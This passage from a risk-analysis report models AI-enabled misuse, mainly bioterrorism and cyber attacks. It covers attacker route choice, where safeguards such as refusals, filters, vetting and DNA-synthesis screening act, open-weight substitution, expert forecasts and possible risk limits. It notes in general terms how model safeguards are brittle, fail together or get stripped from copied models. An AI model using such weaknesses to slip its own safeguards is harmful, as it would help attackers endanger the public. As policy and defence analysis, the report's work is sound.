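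5. Use those probabilities to calculate the expected harm under each defence, and choose the defence that leaves the defender best off.

In symbols, the probability of attack a under defence d is

p(a | d) = P(a has the highest expected payoff for the attacker, given d).

The condition "given d" is what fixed shares leave out.

Banks and colleagues divide uncertainty into chance, the defender's ignorance of V, and the defender's uncertainty about how the attacker decides. They credit this division to Merrick and Parnell. The attacker might, for instance, compare payoffs or copy the last attack in the news. An analyst can give each way of deciding a probability and average the results.

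The spread of choices here comes from the defender's uncertainty about V, whereas in the logit rule it comes from the attacker's mistakes. A single attacker who makes mistakes may take route 1 today and route 2 tomorrow, but a consistent attacker will take the same route on every attempt until something changes, so the defender can learn a good deal about the next attack from observing one.

Solving the problem for only one side reduces the number of probability distributions the analyst must estimate. For a simple game with n players who move at the same time, Joshi and colleagues count n − 1 distributions, compared with n × (n − 1) under Bayesian game theory. Banks and colleagues show that the two approaches give the defender the same answer when the attacker can see the defence and the game allows for many possible "types" of attacker.

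### The two-route example in full

Suppose the defender considers every value of V from 0 to 100 equally likely. A draw of 10 gives payoffs of −3 for route 1 and −0.4 for route 2, so the attacker does not attack. A draw of 30 gives −1 and 0.8, so the attacker takes route 2. A draw of 90 gives 5 and 4.4, so the attacker takes route 1.

With so simple a distribution, no simulation is necessary. Route 2 beats doing nothing when 0.06V is more than 1, which means that V is above 16.7. Route 1 beats route 2 when 0.04V is more than 3, so V has to be above 75. The shares are therefore 16.7 per cent for no attack, 58.3 per cent for route 2 and 25 per cent for route 1. Success per potential attacker, counting those who never attack, is

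0.25 × 0.10 + 0.583 × 0.06 = 0.025 + 0.035 = 6%.

If AI raises the success rate of route 1 to 0.20, route 1 beats route 2 when 0.14V is more than 3, or V is above 21.4. Route 1 now attracts 78.6 per cent of potential attackers and route 2 only 4.8 per cent. Success is

0.786 × 0.20 + 0.048 × 0.06 = 16%.

With the old shares, it would have been 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.035 = 8.5%.

If a safeguard instead cuts the probability of success on route 1 to 0.01, the route's payoff is negative even when V is 100, so no attacker takes it. Every attacker with a V above 16.7 takes route 2, and the overall probability of success is 0.833 × 0.06 = 5%. If the share of attackers on each route had stayed the same, it would have been 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.035 = 3.75%.

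The last two rows of the table add a closed route and a fall in cost:

| Change | No attack | Route 2 | Route 1 | Success if attackers respond | Success with old shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 58.3% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| AI raises route 1 to 0.20 | 16.7% | 4.8% | 78.6% | 16% | 8.5% |
| Safeguard cuts route 1 to 0.01 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 5% | 3.75% |
| Defender closes route 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 6% | 2.5% |
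| AI cuts the cost of route 1 to 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 9% | 6% |

In the worked AI and safeguard cases, the whole gap comes from potential attackers who change routes. When AI improves route 1, the 53.6 per cent of potential attackers with a V between 21.4 and 75 leave route 2, and each becomes 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. That adds 7.5 points to the total, the difference between 8.5 and 16. When the safeguard weakens route 1, a quarter of potential attackers move to route 2 and succeed 6 per cent of the time instead of 1, which adds 1.25 points.

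The gap therefore depends on attackers knowing the new success rates, comparing them correctly and switching routes without spending anything to do so. If a third of them stayed divided across the routes as before out of habit, the overall success rate with AI would be 13.5 per cent instead of 16. If everyone who moved from route 2 to route 1 had to spend 2 units on learning the new route, it would be 14 per cent.

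A defender who can either add the safeguard on route 1 or close route 2, but not both, would choose differently under the two methods. With the old shares, closing route 2 looks better, at 2.5 per cent against 3.75 for the safeguard. Once attackers respond, closing route 2 has no net effect, because the less motivated give up but others move to the route that works more often, and the two effects cancel exactly.

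The effects cancel exactly because V is uniformly distributed. As V rises, an attacker's best payoff rises at a rate equal to the success rate of the chosen route. The average success rate is therefore the best payoff at V = 100, divided by 100. That payoff is 6 at first, 16 with AI and 5 with the safeguard, which gives the three percentages above. Closing route 2 doesn't affect someone who was using route 1. With another distribution, the effects would not cancel exactly, but an analyst would still have to count both.

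In the last row, AI makes route 1 cheaper without making it more likely to work. Successes rise by half, because people switch from route 2 to route 1 and some who would not have attacked now do. A test that measured only success rates would show no uplift, and a calculation that kept the shares fixed would show no added risk.

### If the attacker's values are unknown

Critics say that an analyst who has never met the attacker cannot know what success is worth to them. Adversarial risk analysis asks only for a distribution, but somebody still has to choose it, and the uniform range from 0 to 100 was arbitrary. The analyst can at least check how much the choice matters:

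| Highest possible V | At first | With AI | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| 100 | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| 200 | 8% | 18% | 5.5% |

AI adds 8 to 10 percentage points in every row, so its effect depends little on how motivated attackers are. The safeguard's benefit ranges from 0 to 2.5 points, so a defender would need better information about V to decide whether to buy it. The defender could act on concerns about the AI model without that information.

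Banks and colleagues report that solutions from adversarial risk analysis tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria, because an equilibrium rests on a single estimate of the attacker's judgements. Adversarial risk analysis also requires more computation. In a model by El-Amine, where both sides divide their resources among several targets, an exact solution takes just over a million calculations for two targets and about ten quadrillion for five, so analysts have to approximate solutions to larger problems.

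### If each side tries to outguess the other

A defender who hides a defence has to predict what the attacker expects, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. This problem doesn't arise in the two-route example, because the attacker sees the defence before choosing a route. An AI developer that keeps its monitoring secret does face it.

Rios and Rios Insua stop the reasoning when the defender has no more information to put into it. They then use a distribution that expresses ignorance and check whether the recommendation depends on it. Banks and colleagues add that, according to experiments, people rarely reason more than two levels deep outside highly structured games such as chess.

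In one invented example, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and hijackers cannot see its decision. The model has two classes of attacker, and the more sophisticated class has a probability of 80 per cent. For that class, the government simulates how the attacker would analyse its decision, then stops and treats every remaining belief as equally likely. The more sophisticated attackers attack in 84 per cent of simulations and the others in 39 per cent, which gives an overall probability of 75 per cent. At that probability, using marshals scores 74.0 on the government's scale and not using them scores 45.9. The example's scores imply that marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above about 31 per cent, so they would still be the better choice if the true probability were half the estimate.

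Stopping early doesn't remove the strategic element. In another example, a defender has secretly split its resources equally between two sites and believes that the attacker overestimates the protection at site 1. The defender's best move is to let the attacker see it shift 15 per cent of its total resources to site 2. The attacker then has a 94 per cent chance of choosing site 2, now the better-protected site. This raises the chance that the attack fails from 50 to about 63 per cent. A larger shift would make the attacker suspect that site 1 was weak.

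### If attackers don't optimise

Rios and Rios Insua defend the assumption of rational attackers by citing research on terrorism. They say terrorists tend to use limited resources where they have a good chance of causing serious damage. Aum Shinrikyo fits that description poorly because it kept returning to biological weapons after years of failure. The method lets analysts account for such a group by giving weight to other ways of deciding, but they then have to estimate the weights.

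Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested whether the strict assumption helps or hurts. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain about three decisions that someone might take in the next 30 days, including whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Participants first gave a direct probability that she would. They then estimated the chance of winning she would require before calling one, and her actual chance of winning. Their pay depended partly on accuracy.

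About 30 per cent of the direct forecasts were inconsistent with the same person's other answers. For example, someone might think that May's chance of winning was higher than she required, yet still rate an election as unlikely. The researchers ignored the direct forecasts and calculated new ones from each person's estimates of May's chance of winning and the chance she required, using four rules. The strict rule predicted an election with certainty if the first estimate was higher than the second. The others were the logit rule, the proportional rule, and a version of adversarial risk analysis that allowed for errors in both estimates.

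The strict rule did worse than the direct forecasts because its errors were always as large as possible. The other three did better and performed similarly to one another. Their forecasts were still poor, and about half scored worse than always answering 50 per cent would have.

Thinking about the decision-maker's aims may not have caused the improvement. The payoffs in the experiment ran from 0 to 1, so the logit rule could only produce forecasts between 27 and 73 per cent. Moving an overconfident person's forecasts towards 50 per cent often improves them by itself, and Gomez and colleagues did not compare their rules with direct forecasts moved by the same amount. The 288 forecasts also covered only three events, none involving an attacker. The result is a stronger argument against assuming perfect optimisers than for any particular replacement.

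### Comparing the methods on one problem

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied the main methods (event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these) to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material, to see how far their assumptions and results differed. Rios and Rios Insua use the comparison to argue that modelling the attacker's decision has a practical advantage, because it divides one hard question into parts that different specialists can answer. For example, an intelligence analyst may know what a group wants, while an engineer knows which attacks would work.

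### Applying the idea to AI misuse

Instead of deriving attackers' choices in this way, SaferAI's and GovAI's models rely on direct judgements, such as Righetti's doubling of two attempt rates.

The two component questions that Gomez and colleagues used could replace such a factor. Suppose an expert thinks that a would-be attacker would need a chance of success somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent before trying, and currently expects a chance between 10 and 30 per cent. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two are independent, the expected chance meets the attacker's threshold in about 6 per cent of cases. If AI raised the expected chance to between 30 and 50 per cent, it would meet the threshold in half of all cases, so attempts would rise eightfold rather than double as Righetti assumed.

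These ranges are invented, and a small change in them would greatly alter the result. But they separate what attackers expect from what they require, and experts could investigate both. Attackers' expectations depend on what they have heard about AI as well as on what it can do, and their requirements depend on their aims.

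## Choosing safeguards and setting risk limits

A pathway model can help a defender decide which steps to protect, and it can give a regulator a risk estimate to compare with a limit on acceptable risk. Choosing safeguards is easier because the defender only has to know which option reduces the risk most, while the regulator needs to know how large the risk is.

### Shared steps and bypasses

Suppose attackers have two possible routes but time for only one. Route 1 works 40 per cent of the time and route 2 works 30 per cent. Both lead to a final step that works half the time. Attackers pick the better route, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

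| Safeguard | Route attackers take | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cuts success on route 1 by 90% | 2 | 0.15 |
| Cuts success on route 2 by 90% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cuts success on both routes by 90% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Cuts success at the final step by 50% | 1 | 0.10 |

Halving success at the shared step reduces risk more than almost closing route 1, because attackers can't avoid the shared step. Testing the two route safeguards one at a time understates their value, since one alone cuts the risk by a quarter and the other alone does nothing, but together they cut it by nine-tenths. Before rejecting a safeguard because attackers could take another route, a defender should therefore check whether that route can be closed too.

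If several barriers on the same route fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Three barriers that each let through one attempt in ten would together let through one in 1,000. But if each still fails one time in ten and a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables all three at once, about 1.1 per cent of attempts get through, 11 times as many. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would lower this only to about 1.0 per cent. An AI company could create such a weakness by training its model's refusals and its separate filter on the same examples of dangerous requests, because a request unlike any of them might get past both.

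A barrier that stops nine attempts in ten stops a smaller share of attackers if they can try again. With ten independent tries each, about 65 per cent of attackers would get through. Closing an account after a suspicious request helps partly because each further try then takes more effort or money.

### Where AI safeguards act

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists safeguards such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse some requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. These all act early on the pathway by limiting the help an attacker gets from a model, while other safeguards act later.

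| Safeguard | What it makes harder or less damaging | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters and monitoring | Getting help from one company's model | Other models and other sources of help |
| Vetted access | Using the most capable version | Approved users who intend harm |
| Screening by suppliers | Getting materials | Suppliers that do not screen |
| Public-health and cyber defence | The attack itself, or its effects | Attacks that are too fast or too large for the defence |

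CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes model safeguards and oversight of companies that make synthetic genetic material as two "critical choke points". Oversight of these companies fits the description better, because an attacker who needs the material needs it whichever AI model they use, or even if they use none. But screening by most suppliers may achieve little if a buyer can find one that doesn't screen, which is a good argument for the Belfer Center's recommendation that screening be universal and include checks on the customer.

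CSIS also expects that screening against fixed lists will probably miss some future threats that AI makes possible. If so, one advance in AI could make the laboratory work easier and the screening weaker at the same time. An analyst who multiplied the two barriers' old failure rates would overlook this.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that safeguards in models are often brittle and that few techniques exist for testing whether they would hold up in real conditions. It advises developers to give their test teams at least as much information as an attacker would have, and to account for any difference in time and money between the team and an attacker.

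When attackers are rare, vetting rejects many harmless applicants. Suppose a million people apply for access and ten of them intend harm. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of everyone else turns away about 50,000 harmless people. If the company restricted only a specialised capability that 10,000 people wanted, the same check would wrongly reject about 500. Vetting is also least effective against people with good credentials. But in Righetti's epidemic model, AI greatly reduces the share of expected attacks that come from people with biology doctorates, so vetting would mostly affect the attackers whom AI adds.

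Public-health and cyber defences help whichever route an attacker takes, including one nobody had thought of. Vaccines, disease surveillance and hospital capacity reduce the harm from both successful attacks and natural epidemics. If GovAI's estimate of about $100 billion a year in added harm from epidemics is roughly right, a programme that cut deaths by a tenth would be worth about $10 billion a year, not counting its benefits in natural epidemics. But these defences can take years to build, and people may already have died by the time they start to work.

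### Switching to open-weight models

A company can refuse, monitor or ban only the users of its own closed model. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, attackers can run a private copy of it, so the closed model's safeguards cover only one of two routes to that capability.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests on cyber tasks, described earlier, suggest that open-weight models take four to five months to catch up with closed ones, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Suppose a new capability would enable one extra successful attack a month, and the closed model's safeguards prevent all of them. The safeguards would prevent ten attacks if an open-weight model took ten months to offer the same help, but only five if it took five months.

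The delay is worth more if defenders use it. If they could repair half of the relevant weaknesses in five months, they would also prevent six attacks a year from then on. That pace is plausible for some software flaws, which companies can often fix in weeks, but much less so for vaccine production. The institute's figure also covers only cyber tasks, so the lag in biology may be different.

Some attackers will not switch. Running a large model takes hardware and some skill, so it may be difficult for people who need AI because they lack technical skills. As in the two-route example, a safeguard's benefit depends on how many attackers switch and how well the other route works for them.

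Developers of open-weight models can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is one of the few safeguards that stay with the model when someone copies it. However, according to CSIS, users of one openly released biological design tool reversed this kind of filtering.

Open-weight models also affect what regulators ask of closed ones. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment, which covers protection against theft, if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense if a thief would gain nothing by stealing the model. But it does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model can be worse than an open-weight model at most things and still be better at one dangerous skill.

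### What forecasters expected safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the most direct estimates of how much safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic. In its 2025 study, Williams and colleagues surveyed 22 superforecasters and 46 experts, 27 of whom said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if language models had reached each of 13 levels of capability by early 2026, and if governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

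| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards applied to AI companies and the other to companies that make synthetic genetic material, which would be legally required to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two sets together cut the increase due to AI by about nine-tenths, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1.

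That comparison understates the risk AI adds with the safeguards in place. Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline should fall too. If screening alone lowered the baseline from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, AI would still be adding 0.2 points, twice as much as the table suggests.

A more serious problem is that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked experts to assume that AI companies were required to keep the weights of frontier models closed and had protections against users who try to get around a model's restrictions. If open-weight models catch up within months, the 0.4 per cent figure applies to a world with much stricter rules than the present one.

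Most participants in the study thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and a partner, SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the participants' answers would then put the risk at 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

A later panel did not raise its estimate in this way. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results of the 153-participant laboratory trial came out. Although the virology result was already known, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the panels differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the obvious explanation is that passing the test meant less than the first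 panel had supposed.

The second panel also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about two and five times the actual rates respectively. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. When 65 members of the panel answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

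Parry and colleagues then asked about a future trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold difference in laboratory success therefore raised the estimated risk a little more than twofold, as if about a third of the original risk came from people whose success depended on such help. That is reasonable, because the question covered accidental releases, and some deliberate attackers would already be experts.

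### How aviation sets a limit

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. Under certification guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner may have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious airliner accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the total equally among them.

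European rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of probability estimates and fixed rules in all five industries they reviewed: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations.

Copying aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour would not make sense for AI. For a model in service all year, or 8,760 hours, that is about one in 114,000 a year. But an air crash might kill 300 people, while the epidemics in the institute's survey kill at least 100,000, so keeping expected deaths the same would require a limit of about one in 38 million a year. Aviation engineers can support a figure that small with failure rates from long testing and service, and by showing that backup systems fail independently, but nobody has comparable data on attackers.

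A regulator could choose a looser limit, but would still have to settle questions that aviation settled long ago, including what counts as a catastrophe and whether the limit applies to total risk or only to the marginal risk from AI. The regulator would also have to divide the limit among developers. If ten developers shared a limit of 0.1 per cent a year, each might get 0.01 per cent, but their risks don't simply add up, because an attacker may use one company's model for one step of an attack and another's for the next.

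The rule for handling uncertainty could matter more than any of these. Suppose an analyst thinks a model's yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. The arithmetic mean is about 0.5 per cent, and the geometric mean is 0.1 per cent. Under a limit of 0.2 per cent, the model fails by the first measure and passes by the second. Forecasters disagree at least this widely in practice. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more.

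Estimates also change after a model's release. With networks like the one the Berkeley researchers propose, new evidence could raise a model's estimated risk from below the limit in March to above it in June. A licence would have to state what happens in that case.

Touzet and colleagues outline such a system, in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. The researchers leave the level of those limits to policymakers.

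### What the rules require now

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* comes closest to this. A company that signs it agrees to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The company may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

However, the company writes its own definition of acceptable risk. Its risk estimates can be purely verbal, such as "moderate". It must define risk tiers by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates to them. It could therefore model a pathway carefully and still base its decision mostly on a capability test.

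A pathway model can also help the company meet two other duties. The company must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the AI model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. It must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. For an AI model that relies on refusals, one such condition might be the release of an equally capable open-weight model.

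The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, the law behind it. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign the code.

American guidance is weaker. Under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft, developers assessing a threat profile should consider how many people might want to do harm, what other tools those people have, and what barriers already exist. Each developer then judges the result against its own tolerance for risk, which may change if the expected benefits grow. NIST, the institute's parent agency, describes all of this as voluntary in its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). One useful idea in the draft, mostly missing from the other documents,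 is that developers should compare their past risk predictions with what happened.

### What companies promise

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. To count as plausible, a risk needs an identifiable causal pathway from the model's capability to severe harm. This requirement excludes vague fears, but also any pathway that nobody has thought of yet. The framework doesn't require a probability for each step in the pathway.

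Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the type of attacker and how much a model could help them. In the May 2025 version of its policy, a model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A February 2026 version separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. Like other capability thresholds, these don't cover how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

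Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Meta scored highest on risk modelling at 41 per cent, followed by xAI at 31. The other ten companies scored between 4 and 29. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. No company had published probabilities or severities for its scenarios, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

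These scores measure what the documents promise, so a company that models risks carefully but writes little about it would score badly. They also depend on the scorers' priorities. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues' assessment is a project of SaferAI, which also builds risk models and helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. It covers Anthropic's 2025 policy, not the 2026 version. The absence of probabilities is easier to verify than the scores, since anyone can check the frameworks for them.

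### Should limits be binding?

Every company already accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards. One reason to set a binding number is that outsiders have nothing definite to dispute if the company doesn't state that level. Another is that a company can move an unstated or voluntary limit when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

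A fixed numerical limit would also stop companies from judging themselves by one another. Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its promises. California now fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but this could weaken standards further if companies respond by promising less.

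The main argument against risk limits is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce them. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, ten times a limit of 0.1 per cent, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. Regulators would therefore have to rely on risk models, and developers would have good reasons to choose scenarios and experts that gave low estimates. Bank regulators faced this problem when they let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and they later set a minimum for the results.

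A binding limit could also move the risk instead of reducing it. If it applied only to closed models, or only in some countries, attackers could use models the limit didn't cover, while hospitals and security companies lost access to the best models.

How much risk safeguards must remove depends heavily on the estimate of how much AI adds. In the institute's forecasts, the median expert thought that AI which helped half of non-experts make a virus would add 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk. If a regulator allowed AI to add 0.2 points, safeguards would have to remove about 79 per cent of the increase. They would have to remove 98 per cent if the true increase were ten times larger than the experts' figure, and the limit would be met without safeguards if it were ten times smaller.

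Because the probability estimates vary so widely, regulators would do better for now to make the safeguards binding and use the estimates to decide roughly how strict to be. Inspectors can check what share of suppliers screen their customers, or how often a skilled test team gets past a model's restrictions. Regulators could also apply aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, by requiring developers to show that no single bypass opens the whole pathway. Developers should still have to publish their probability estimates, because regulators can't learn how accurate the estimates are without a record made in advance.
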